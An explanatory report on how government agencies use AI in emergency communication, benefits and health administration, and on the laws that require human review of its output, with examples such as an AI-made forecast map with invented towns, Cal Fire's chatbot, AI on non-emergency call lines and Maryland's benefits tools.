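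Social media platforms can introduce errors by automatically translating an agency's correct message. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, the National Hurricane Center posted a message on Facebook with the right Spanish term for storm surge. Facebook's automatic translation showed English-speaking readers "cyclonic dizziness" instead. The agency can't review that output, but it can put the English and Spanish in the same post so that fewer people need Facebook's translation.

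### A forecast map with invented towns

Lack of time doesn't explain every mistake in emergency communication. Mellen's *‘Whata Bod’* describes a wind forecast that the Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted on a Saturday. The map showed two nonexistent places in Idaho, "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". The agency confirmed that staff had used AI to create the base map.

Checking the map against an ordinary one would have revealed the error. The agency said it had corrected the map quickly, but it deleted the post on Monday, the same day the Washington Post asked about it. In November another office, in Rapid City, South Dakota, had posted a forecast with misspelt place names and the Google Gemini logo. The agency didn't confirm whether AI had made that one.

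High winds were unlikely in the Idaho forecast, so the mistake probably did little harm beyond embarrassing the agency. A similar mistake on a flood map could leave people unsure whether their town was in danger. The Weather Service said that AI was uncommon in its public material but not prohibited. A narrower rule would be more useful than a ban. For example, staff could use AI to draft the caption and ordinary mapping software to add place names from an official database.

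### California's fire chatbot and evacuation orders

In May 2025 California launched Ask CAL FIRE, a chatbot on the website of Cal Fire, the state's fire agency. The California Governor's Office promised "near-real-time emergency information" in *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025). Reporters tested the chatbot that spring and summer, and The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) describes the results.

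The chatbot couldn't provide information about evacuation orders. When reporters asked who issues them, it sometimes correctly answered law enforcement and sometimes replied that it didn't know. When asked whether the Ranch Fire was contained, it gave a six-day-old figure of 50%, although the current figure was 85%. It listed emergency supplies for an "evacuation kit" but not for a "go bag", even though the linked site used that term.

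The Markup found no invented answers. Limiting the chatbot to two official websites seems to have prevented those, but it didn't keep the information current. The old containment figure made the fire look less controlled than it was, so a reader would probably have been too careful. An old answer about evacuations could easily make a reader not careful enough, because the agency might have ordered people to leave since the last update.

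Issac Sanchez, Cal Fire's deputy chief of communications, agreed that people could reasonably expect answers about evacuations. He suggested that if a fire had no evacuation orders, the chatbot should say there didn't appear to be any. That answer would be dangerous if the data were even an hour old. A safer answer would link to the county's live evacuation map, show when the county last updated it, and tell people to leave if they feel threatened.

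Sanchez and a team of about four tested the chatbot before launch with questions they expected the public to ask. Residents who say "go bag" could have helped test it, as volunteers do with AskCA. Cal Fire gave the reporters no accuracy score. The agency was revising the chatbot's answers at the time, so they may have improved since.

### AI on the non-emergency line

Police and 911 centres also take calls about towed cars, barking dogs and old break-ins on a separate number. Many now have AI answer that number first, so that dispatchers are free for emergencies. The published figures mostly count the calls that the AI kept away from dispatchers:

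- In Richmond, Virginia, AI handles about 10% to 15% of non-emergency calls entirely and sends another 5% to other city agencies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Callers aren't told that they are speaking to AI, and its responses were not always consistent.
- In Halton, Ontario, AI has answered over 41,000 calls since October 2025 and handled more than 14% of them alone, according to Halton Regional Police Service's *SARA AI*.
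- The San Diego County Sheriff's Office diverted almost 20% of calls from 911 dispatchers in the first week, according to Figueroa (2026), in *Calif. sheriff’s department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*.
- In Idaho Falls, AI handled 62% of calls and transferred 38%, Local News 8 reports. Emergency officers review all the calls it handles before sending them to responders.
- Arlington County, Virginia, redirected about 285 calls a day, according to Kane, in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*.

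These percentages aren't directly comparable. San Diego's supplier, Motorola Solutions, gives a "deflection rate" of 71%, far above the sheriff's early figure. The system may have improved, but the supplier may also be counting calls that went to a new team of employees working from home.

Diverting calls seems to help the people who need a dispatcher. On one Tuesday, callers to San Diego's non-emergency line who reached a dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. But two days are weak evidence, since one bad accident can change a day's waiting time.

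None of the figures measures how often a system missed an emergency. The accounts from Halton, San Diego and Arlington include no error rate. Idaho Falls had a "success rate" of 94%, but this is hard to interpret without a definition of success. If one in 1,000 calls to a non-emergency line is an emergency, a system that missed every emergency could still be right about 99.9% of calls.

Missing even a small share of emergencies would also matter on a busy line. Peel Police, near Toronto, receive about 300,000 non-emergency calls a year. If 300 of those were emergencies and the AI missed 5% of them, 15 people a year would not get urgent help when they first called. Peel has published no details of how its system recognises an emergency, according to The Pointer's *AI is now screening non-emergency calls to Peel Police* (2026). A centre could estimate its own miss rate by making test calls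 and by checking whether callers dialled 911 soon after the AI closed their calls.

Automatic transfer is the main safeguard. Halton's system passes a call to a person if the situation becomes an emergency, the caller needs another language, something unusual happens, or the software can't understand or help. But software can misunderstand a call without detecting a problem. MobileSyrup's *Toronto police will soon use AI for non-emergency calls* describes a man in Halton whose parked car had been hit. The AI told him he didn't need to report it because he hadn't been in the car. It never asked whether he owned the car, and an operator later said he should have reported the collision.

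A transfer also requires someone to answer. When San Diego's system can't handle a call, the caller joins the queue for a dispatcher. The centre had vacancies in 17 of its 115 dispatcher posts. If the AI failed during a storm, all its calls would join that queue at once. Centres should practise for such a failure before they reduce staff. Winnipeg's police cautiously tested their system for a few monitored hours a week and then a few hours a day (Winnipeg Police Service, 2025).

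### A narrow use on the 911 line

New Orleans uses AI on 911 calls, but only for duplicate reports of car crashes (Tyler, 2026, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*). Someone must already have reported the crash, every operator must be busy, and the new call must come from within 200 metres. The AI asks whether the call is about that crash. Any response except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person.

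If the caller says yes, the AI explains that the centre knows about the crash. It asks anyone who was involved or has more information to stay on the line, and tells everyone else they may hang up. This is a good design because the AI doesn't have to judge how serious the call is, and any confusion sends the call to a person. The remaining risk is that a witness sees a car has caught fire, assumes the centre already knows, and hangs up.

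The centre has used the tool for two years and describes it as a success, but Tyler's report includes no count of wrongly ended calls. The centre records all calls, so staff could listen to a sample for details that the first caller hadn't reported.

### Translating text messages to 911

The dispatcher has a harder job when AI translates an emergency message. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit to an Ohio 911 centre whose system translates texts in 55 languages. A dispatcher there handles every message and sees both the original and the translation, but usually can't read the original to check the translation.

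The software company had given the centre no evaluation data, and no human translator checked messages during or after an emergency. Two of the visitors had trouble when they tried the system in their own languages. It supported only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in texts. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, although most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. One visit can't establish an error rate, but these problems would affect many ordinary messages in those languages.

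People who text the centre aren't told that software is translating, and they don't see the translation or the language it detected. Court and colleagues recommend showing both sides the translation, which would help a texter who reads some English but could slow the exchange. The centre also has human interpreters for voice calls, who helped with about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024. Dispatchers already ask people who text whether they can call safely. If they can, moving to a call with an interpreter is the better fallback. For someone hiding from an attacker, a doubtful translation may still be the best option.

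### Summaries for commanders and reports afterwards

A commander at a large fire may receive hundreds of messages, so a short summary is tempting. There is little public evidence about how well AI writes such summaries. The State of Maryland's *Maryland AI Use Cases* lists a tool that helps its emergency management department process data for incident summaries, and another that the department intends to use to draft messages during emergencies. Neither entry includes accuracy figures or review steps.

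The worst risk is probably that an AI summary omits a report, such as a later message about someone trapped in a street that the summary lists as clear. Staff could send reports of trapped people, injured crew and blocked escape routes directly to the commander, and use AI to summarise the rest. Each line of the summary should link to the original message and show its time.

After the event, staff have time for a proper review. MobileSyrup mentions an AI-generated police report in Utah in which an officer turned into a frog during a traffic stop. Any reader would question that, but a wrong street or time is much harder to notice. The officer who was there should check those details before signing the report, ideally on the same day.

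## What must be checked in health-care and benefits administration?

People who qualify for health cover or food aid can lose it through a clerical failure. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) describes how this happened in Missouri, where applicants for food benefits had to complete a phone interview. Some called ten or twenty times without getting through, and callers gave up on 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. Nearly half of the state's denials were procedural, meaning they were for a missed step rather than ineligibility. A federal judge ruled that this violated applicants' right to due process.

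An AI tool that misreads a pay slip can have the same result as Missouri's overloaded call centre. The person affected may have no way to see the mistake. A letter saying that someone worked too few hours doesn't help much if it leaves out the number of hours the software found. A patient usually won't know that a summary left out part of their medical history.

Agencies can't rely on appeals to find these errors. Daw and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's mistakes. A low number of appeals may mean only that people gave up, so agencies have to do most of the checking before they send a notice.

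From January 2027, states must renew many adults' Medicaid twice a year and verify more people's work, according to Code for America (2026). In Maryland, the new rules affect about 320,000 of the 1.47 million people on Medicaid. If everyone affected renewed twice a year instead of once, caseworkers would process about 320,000 more renewals each year.

### Four tasks that need different checks

An assistant that explains coverage has to use the rule that applies in the right place on the right date. In May 2026, Code for America (2026) announced that it was working with Anthropic to build tools for benefits caseworkers, starting with food aid. StateScoop reported that one of them, the SNAP Policy Navigator, uses Claude to give caseworkers federal, state and county guidance. Caseworkers need to see which government issued each passage of guidance and when it took effect, especially in the months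 around a rule change. These details matter because caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment rarely overruled a wrong suggestion.

When software extracts figures from an application or document, a clerk can check them against the original, ideally with both on the same screen.

The caseworker needs to check each notice against the case record to make sure the reason, amount and deadline are right. If the agency translates the notice, a translator needs to check the translation against the English.

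A clinician who has read the patient's records needs to review AI advice on whether to approve care. A clerk can see whether a request for knee surgery is complete but can't judge whether the patient needs the operation.

Some advice for caseworkers allows them to use AI to explain rules but not to apply those rules to a person. Coyne (2026) wrote *AI Ethics Recommendations for Case Managers at OLHSA* as a public-policy student, for a Michigan agency that helps people find housing, benefits and other support. Coyne suggests that staff could ask ChatGPT to explain changes to Medicaid but should not use AI to "make or inform" a decision about anyone's eligibility. This limit is easy to follow, but it would also rule out software that only finds the income figure on a pay slip.

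Coyne also advises against using chatbots for intake, because people should reach a human when they first make contact. This is good advice for an agency with enough staff to answer. In a call centre like Missouri's, a chatbot that helped people complete the right form could prevent some denials, provided a person reviewed the refusals.

### One Medicaid renewal, from pay slip to notice

Suppose a warehouse worker in a state with the new rules has to show 80 hours of work in a month. She worked 84 hours and has two pay slips, each for 42 hours. She speaks mainly Spanish and uploads photographs of the slips through an app. An error could enter at any of these stages:

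| Stage | Possible error | Who could catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upload | One slip is missing from the photographs | The worker, if the app shows what it received |
| Reading the slips | The software records 42 hours instead of 84 | The worker, or a caseworker who opens the images |
| Matching with other records | A database still lists a job she has left | The worker, or a caseworker who asks her |
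| Applying the rules | The software overlooks an exemption | A policy specialist who tests it with sample cases |
| Summarising the file | The summary omits a letter about an illness | A caseworker who reads the file |
| Deciding | A caseworker accepts the result without checking | A supervisor who re-examines a sample of decisions |
| Drafting the notice | The letter gives the wrong deadline | A caseworker who compares it with the record |
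| Translating the notice | "You must reply" becomes "you may reply" | A qualified translator |

The easiest check comes right after the upload, when the app could display "84 hours in March" and ask the worker to confirm it before anyone at the agency opens the case. She knows her own hours better than any caseworker does, but she probably doesn't know every exemption in the Medicaid rules, so her confirmation can't be the only check.

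Later checks often miss earlier mistakes because staff compare one output with another. If a record wrongly lists 42 hours, a caseworker will find that a letter with the same figure matches it, and a translator will then carry the error into Spanish. To find the mistake, someone has to check the pay slips or ask the worker about their hours.

An agency could require a caseworker to open the original documents before sending any notice that ends or reduces cover. The caseworker should record which documents they opened, and a supervisor could repeat the check on a sample of cases.

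Errors in the rules themselves need a different check. In *Barry v. Lyon*, a case Daw and colleagues mention, an agency had added an automated match that imposed an eligibility condition beyond the federal ones. Comparing each person's documents with the output wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the software was correctly applying a condition that shouldn't have existed. Policy staff have to test the rules on made-up cases with known answers, both before launch and whenever the law changes.

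### Maryland's benefits assistant and caseworker tools

In November 2025 Maryland announced that it would use Claude on both sides of the benefits process. Anthropic describes a virtual assistant that will help residents apply for SNAP, Medicaid, temporary cash assistance and WIC, a nutrition programme for mothers and young children. It will also point out other programmes they might qualify for. Residents will also be able to update their information and track applications, according to the Maryland Governor's Office's *Maryland Governor Wes Moore Announces Landmark AI Partnership*.

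Maryland caseworkers will use Claude to verify eligibility and look up policy in complicated cases, according to Axios' *Maryland taps AI for housing and government benefits* (2025). Anthropic says the state was processing more than 150,000 documents a month by hand. The Diamondback (2025), the University of Maryland's student newspaper, noted that the announcement didn't specify exactly how workers would use Claude or how many would get it.

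Officials argue mainly that the tools will improve access and speed. Governor Wes Moore said they would help people get essential services "quickly and effectively". Speed matters in a state where applicants can wait up to 30 days for food benefits. The Governor's Office also credits a bilingual Claude chatbot from June 2025 with reducing calls during a summer food programme that reached more than 600,000 people. The office gives no figure for how often the chatbot's answers were correct, and its announcement describes no review step for the new tools.

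Maryland may be able to check every document. At one minute per document, comparing the extracted figures with the originals for 150,000 documents would take 2,500 hours a month, the work of about sixteen full-time employees. If only one document in ten could lead to a loss of benefits, checking just those would take 250 hours a month, and Maryland could check a random sample of the rest.

Maryland's SNAP payment error rate was 13.64% in the 2024 fiscal year, which could cost the state up to $240 million a year under new federal rules, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026). Because that rate leaves out wrongful refusals, a manager trying to lower it would naturally check approvals more carefully than refusals. Maryland would need a separate sample of refusals to see whether its tools were turning away eligible people.

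*The State of Maryland’s Responsible AI Policy* (2025), from the Maryland Department of Information Technology, classifies AI that influences eligibility for essential services as high-risk. The agency must complete a risk assessment before deployment, reduce the risks it finds and monitor the system afterwards. The policy doesn't specify who reviews which results, or require a person to check each one.

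The policy prohibits fully automated decisions only for uses in its "unacceptable risk" category, such as unlawful surveillance, although the Southern Maryland Chronicle reported that it allows no automated decisions without human input. An automated eligibility decision would ordinarily be high-risk, and the policy permits high-risk uses with safeguards. Other laws may still require a person to make the decision.

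Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-803, requires agencies to record in their inventories of high-risk AI whether each system makes a decision by itself or only informs one, and whether it had an impact assessment before deployment. The public can't easily find these details, because the State of Maryland's public list of AI uses gives a system, a title and a short description but has no field for either.

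Some of the titles are also wrong. The list labels a meeting transcription tool "Predictive Healthcare Analytics". It uses "Generative Research Assistant" for both the Department of Human Services' planned public chatbot and a tool that would automate caseworkers' reports of client interactions. The descriptions are clearer, but none of the department's entries mentions who would check the output.

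Maryland is also leading a multi-state project, funded by a $1.2 million grant, to build AI tools that verify work for SNAP and Medicaid. The Maryland Governor's Office estimates that the new work requirements affect up to 80,000 people on food aid and about 300,000 on Medicaid. The Southern Maryland Chronicle reports that the grant supports testing with human oversight in sandboxes, which are test environments kept apart from live cases. Testing should start there, and the test files should include blurred photographs, missing pages and people with several employers, because a tool that works on tidy pay slips may fail on the documents people actually send.

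### Other states and the case against their tools

Several other states have started or planned similar projects, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. Some are introducing chatbots that answer Medicaid members' questions about eligibility. Florida's 2027 budget includes money for an AI system to check SNAP eligibility. New Hampshire is using Google's Gemini to simplify how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim. California's health-care department uses Claude for unspecified internal workflows.

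Kevin De Liban, the founder of the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, objects that states adopt these systems before they understand them. He successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set how much home care people on Medicaid received and cut the hours of thousands of residents. The state hadn't projected how large the cuts would be, and for more than a year and a half nobody on its staff could explain how the algorithm worked.

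De Liban's objection to the Arkansas system also applies to a language model that reads pay slips, though the two work very differently, because a caseworker can't correct a result without knowing where it came from. The agency could meet much of the objection by showing the caseworker the exact line on the pay slip that the model used. With a tool that scores a person's need for care, the caseworker would also have to know how it weighed each answer.

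De Liban told Axios that states should vet the technology properly or use "a lower-tech way" of running their programmes. The article includes no reply from officials in Florida, New Hampshire or Arkansas. Maryland's case for speed is a partial answer, because waiting for manual processing also harms people, but it doesn't address the objection that staff may be unable to explain a cut.

Amanda Renteria, Code for America's chief executive, suggests trying a system in small counties first and watching for sharp drops in eligibility. The January rule changes will make such drops hard to interpret, since many people may lose Medicaid under the new rules whether or not AI makes mistakes. A state could solve this by having staff process a random tenth of renewals without AI. If people in the AI-assisted group lost coverage noticeably more often than those in the staff-only group, the tool would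 probably be the cause.

Agencies that run unemployment benefits use AI both to help claimants and to look for fraud. Maryland's Department of Labor has a $1.4 million project with Code for America that covers both, the Southern Maryland Chronicle reports. A bad answer from a help tool may delay a claim, while a false fraud flag can lead the state to stop paying someone who has just lost their job. An investigator should therefore contact the employer and the claimant before payments stop.

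### Who must check a translated health notice?

US health programmes have a specific rule on machine translation, set out in the regulations under Section 1557, the anti-discrimination provision of the 2010 Affordable Care Act. The National Health Law Program (2024), a legal advocacy group, explains that Section 1557 covers recipients of federal funds, federal health programmes, and insurance marketplaces and their plans. State Medicaid agencies receive federal money, so the rule applies to their notices.

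A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any one of three conditions applies, according to the text in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*:

- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

A letter ending someone's Medicaid meets at least the first two criteria and usually the third, while a poster advertising a health fair might meet none.

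The translation requirement is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down gender-identity provisions in the same regulations. The health department confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions "remain in force", and the translation requirement was still in the federal code in July 2026.

This standard is stricter than much of the advice staff receive. Coyne, for example, recommends consulting someone proficient in the language before finalising an AI translation. A caseworker who grew up speaking Vietnamese would be proficient but might not know the Vietnamese terms for "deductible" or "fair hearing", and proficiency alone doesn't make someone a qualified translator.

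The rule doesn't explicitly require review before release. Reviewing a termination notice after it is sent would make little sense, since the person could miss the deadline while waiting for a corrected copy. Pre-approved templates would also keep the work manageable here, because staff would only need to check the names, dates and amounts in each letter. If AI writes a new explanation for each person, a translator has to read every one.

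Clearer English would also help, because a sentence that English speakers misread is hard to translate well, and a reviewer may not notice that the translation has the wrong meaning. Code for America's project in Maryland includes redesigning confusing Medicaid notices with the nonprofit Public Policy Lab.

The rule is harder to apply to chatbots. If a resident asks about Medicaid in Spanish, a model can write its answer directly in Spanish, and it is unclear whether that counts as machine translation. Either way, no translator could review the answer before the resident read it. It would be safer for translators to approve passages on income limits, deadlines and appeals in advance, and for the chatbot to show those passages word for word.

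### Who may refuse treatment?

Prior authorisation is a requirement that an insurer approve a treatment before the patient receives it. In January 2026 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, began a prior authorisation pilot called WISeR in six states. Technology companies use AI to help screen requests for selected services, which can speed up approvals, but a licensed clinician must make any decision that a request doesn't meet Medicare's coverage rules.

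California applies a similar principle to health insurers. Under SB 1120, a state law that took effect in January 2025, AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue must make that decision. The ban on delay matters because a request that sits in a queue for three weeks can harm a patient even if no one has refused it.

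Both rules require human review where a mistake would keep someone from getting care. In Utah's acne pilot, the risk is instead that the AI prescribes something the patient shouldn't receive, so physicians started by approving its prescriptions. Which outputs need a clinician's review depends on which error would do more harm.

A licence shows that a reviewer is qualified to judge a request, but they may not have examined it. This is a concern in the Medicare pilot because the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. A clinician who sees only an AI summary and a recommendation to refuse may have little reason to open the full record.

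Medicare or a state regulator could check whether clinicians properly review AI-recommended refusals by recording how long they spend on each one and which records they open. It could also plant some wrong AI recommendations to refuse and count how many the clinicians overrule. Successful appeals would provide further evidence, though only about patients who appealed.

### False summaries and missed case notes

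Clinicians and social workers also use AI to summarise records, and a mistake in a summary can affect care even when no one makes a formal decision. In January 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had authorised generative AI chat tools for use with patient information but had no formal mechanism for identifying, tracking and resolving the risks to patients. Without one, a doctor who spotted an error could correct that record, but other clinics might never hear about it.

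In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people about AI in British public services. One described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary had "called out something completely different". The interviewee said that if the social worker hadn't read the summary, the client might not have received the right care plan.

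The story is second-hand and leaves out what the summary got wrong, so it can't show how common such errors are. British councils may not know how common they are. Lyu and colleagues found that councils rarely mentioned error rates or near misses when discussing AI. A button marked "this summary was wrong", with a box for the reason, would let staff report a near miss in a few seconds. The reports would still undercount errors, because staff can't report the ones they don't notice.

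*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), a Canadian study, tested a language model on a related task, finding the notes that matter in a long case. The researchers worked with a large child-welfare agency that wanted to understand why some families stayed in its system so long. Each family has a service plan with activities, such as a parent learning to control their anger. The researchers gave the model one case note and one activity at a time, and told it to summarise the note, then answer yes or no on whether the summary showed work on the activity.

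One researcher read all 6,031 notes from 100 cases and labelled them by hand, consulting two colleagues from the agency about the unclear ones. The team then compared these labels with the model's:

| Length of case | Agreement | Kappa | Irrelevant notes the model picked | Relevant notes the model missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
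| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388 days or more | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The model did worse on the longer cases, mostly because it picked out more irrelevant notes. Cases lasting 233 to 387 days averaged about 59 notes. At the measured rates, the model would miss about five relevant notes in such a case and pick out eleven irrelevant ones.

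The two kinds of mistake need different checks. Irrelevant notes in the selection waste the caseworker's time but do little harm, because the caseworker will soon spot them when reading. The five relevant notes the model missed are more dangerous because the caseworker has no reason to look for them. A supervisor could estimate how many relevant notes the model misses by reading a random sample of those it rejected.

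The researchers used a small version of Llama 3.1, which they could run on local computers to protect the families' privacy. Current models would almost certainly do better. Some of the mistakes came from the set-up. The team had removed names, so when a plan required a particular parent to do something, the model accepted a note about anyone doing it. It also missed notes that used a hospital's initials or the mental-health term "Form 1". A list of local abbreviations would probably prevent many of those misses.

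A better model wouldn't remove disagreements about what counts as relevant. One plan called for the agency to help separated parents work with a family mediator. Instead, the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them over visits, which wasn't part of the job. Moon's colleagues at the agency thought managers might not count this as work on the plan, but that it could count as the kind of support caseworkers often give to build trust. The agency would have to settle such questions before it could fairly judge whether a model's answers were right.

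Service plans also went out of date. In the longest cases, new problems such as drug use or an arrest often took priority over the original goals, so fewer notes related to the plan. A tool that only looked for progress on the old goals could miss the family's most urgent problem. Moon and colleagues suggest that a growing gap between the notes and the plan could prompt a caseworker to revisit the case. The caseworker would still have to read the recent notes, including those the model had marked as irrelevant, to find out what had changed.

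## When does the law require human review, and what can a resident do about a wrong answer?

General laws on government AI mostly require human review for decisions about a particular person, such as whether to grant a benefit. They seldom require anyone to check a chatbot's answer about an appeal deadline. A resident who relies on a wrong answer has to turn to other areas of law, which often provide little help.

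The EU has the AI Act and an older data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Canada has a directive for federal departments. In the United States, the rules vary by state, and New York and California take very different approaches.

| Rule | What triggers it | What a person must do, or be able to do | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI, including tools that assess eligibility for benefits or classify emergency calls | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Applies from December 2027 |
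| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Check the substance; otherwise the agency must label the text | Has applied since August 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Take a real part in the decision, unless an exception applies | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A system that makes or supports an administrative decision | Make the final decision at the two highest impact levels | In force |
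| New York State Technology Law, Article 5 | Software that automates, supports or replaces agencies' decisions | Approve, deny or modify the result | Repealed before it took effect |
| California's SB 896 | Generative AI that communicates directly with people about state services and benefits | Be available for contact; no review required | In force since January 2025 |

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

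A tool can be high-risk under the AI Act even if an employee makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of software that recommends to a case handler whether someone should get unemployment benefit. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a specific application is also high-risk. In emergency centres, software that analyses a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency is high-risk, but software that only transcribes the call is not.

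A European version of the policy assistants that American caseworkers use could therefore be high-risk when staff ask about one applicant's case. A general question about the rules might not make it high-risk, but a caseworker could easily ask both kinds of question in the same chat.

The Act exempts some tools that do only narrow or preparatory work. The Commission applies this exemption to software that translates benefit applications and to software that summarises medical reports for a case handler. For the summaries, its reason is that the case handler "must review the relevant information in the reports" before deciding.

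That exemption has the same weakness as the American one for AI that isn't a principal basis for a decision. If case handlers in practice read only the summary, the agency may not find out, because the exemption removes the high-risk duties that might have led it to check.

Developers of tools that remain high-risk have to make human oversight possible. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what software produces. Another article requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

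Neither article requires someone to check every output. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border work. No equivalent safeguard applies to a refusal of benefits.

The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much responsibility on developers, because the design of a tool and the conditions in which people use it also cause bias. It also finds the duty to make overseers aware of bias hard to enforce. The DeepMind experiment supports part of this criticism, since a warning didn't prevent overreliance, and warning every caseworker in a benefits office could likewise change very little.

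These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for AI in benefits and emergency calls. Systems already in use by then are generally covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that started using a benefits tool in 2026 could therefore run it for more than three years before the oversight rules applied.

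Legislators postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

### When can human review replace a label?

The AI Act's transparency rules took effect earlier, on 2 August 2026. Developers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Agencies must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it.

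The European Commission (2026) explains this exception in its guidelines. A weather institute that posts an AI-generated storm warning on social media has to label it if nobody has reviewed it, but a civil protection agency doesn't have to label a warning that a public official approved before release. The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the approval. An agency that approved a flood warning in French and then had software translate it into Arabic would probably need to review the Arabic version or label it.

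The rule covers only published text, not a letter to one person or a chatbot answer that only the user can see. It therefore gives agencies a reason to review a public notice about library hours but not an AI-drafted letter with an appeal deadline, where a mistake could do much more harm.

Under California's SB 896, a state agency that uses generative AI to communicate directly with someone about services or benefits must disclose this and explain how to contact an employee. This helps a resident who already doubts an answer, but the law doesn't require anyone to check the answer before it is sent. Texas also requires its agencies to tell people when they are interacting with AI, even if it is obvious.

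### Solely automated decisions in Europe and Canada

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent, or authorised by a law that includes suitable safeguards.

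Public agencies mostly depend on the last of these, so the protection is weaker than the word "ban" suggests. Germany, for example, allows its tax offices to issue fully automated assessments. A legislature can remove the employee from a routine decision as long as it protects people in other ways.

The Commission has proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR to make automated decisions easier. In March 2026, the campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a draft from the EU's member states appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed their final position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing Article 22 still applies for now.

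Canada's directive bases the reviewer's role on the effect of the decision. Before a federal department uses a system to make or support an administrative decision, it fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which puts the system at one of four levels. Effects at level I are small and easy to reverse, while those at level IV are very serious and permanent. The system may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. At every level, the department must tell people how they can challenge the decision.

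The directive is easier to apply than the EU rules because the department knows before launch whether a person has to decide. But it doesn't specify what that person must read before deciding, and departments score their own questionnaires. It also covers decisions, not general advice, so it would ordinarily exclude a tax chatbot like Charlie.

### New York's repealed requirement

New York has twice enacted a human-review requirement and repealed it before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2024 as part of the LOADinG Act. That version required meaningful human review when state agencies used automated systems for certain functions, according to the newsletter Byte Back. Lawmakers removed the requirement in February 2025.

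A second law restored part of it in December 2025 and extended it to local agencies. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025) tied the review to impact assessments, which the person responsible for the review had to sign. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) then repealed the whole article, and Hochul signed the repeal in February 2026.

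Most of what remains protects public employees. Until July 2028, agencies may not use AI to take over employees' existing duties. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank critical of the law, argues in *New York’s LOADinG Act* that this prevents AI from doing almost any task that civil servants do now. That reading is probably too broad, since the state's definition of AI covers only systems whose output directly affects the public, and the think tank found no formal disputes that had tested the rule. The protections may keep an employee involved in a benefits decision, but they don't require that employee to check the AI's output.

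### When is a reviewer's part more than a signature?

An official who approves every AI recommendation without reading it is still formally part of the process. All the review rules therefore depend on some way to tell real review from automatic approval.

New York's repealed text defined "meaningful human review" as review by people who understand the tool's risks and limitations, have training in its use, and can approve, deny or modify its decisions. An agency could prove most of this with a training record and a job description. But a reviewer can have full authority and rarely use it well, as happened with the caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment, who were free to reject any suggestion.

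The Commission's guidelines on labels define review as "the deliberate examination of the substance" by someone who knows the subject, and it must include checking facts. A spell-check, an automated review or a cursory approval doesn't count. The Commission wrote this test for published text, but it would make as much sense for a notice ending someone's benefits.

European courts have also looked at how much the AI output affected the result. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency whose automated scores helped banks decide on loans. It held that producing a score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 still applied even though a bank employee formally refused the loan. This is close to the US personnel office's "functional, not formal" test for hiring.

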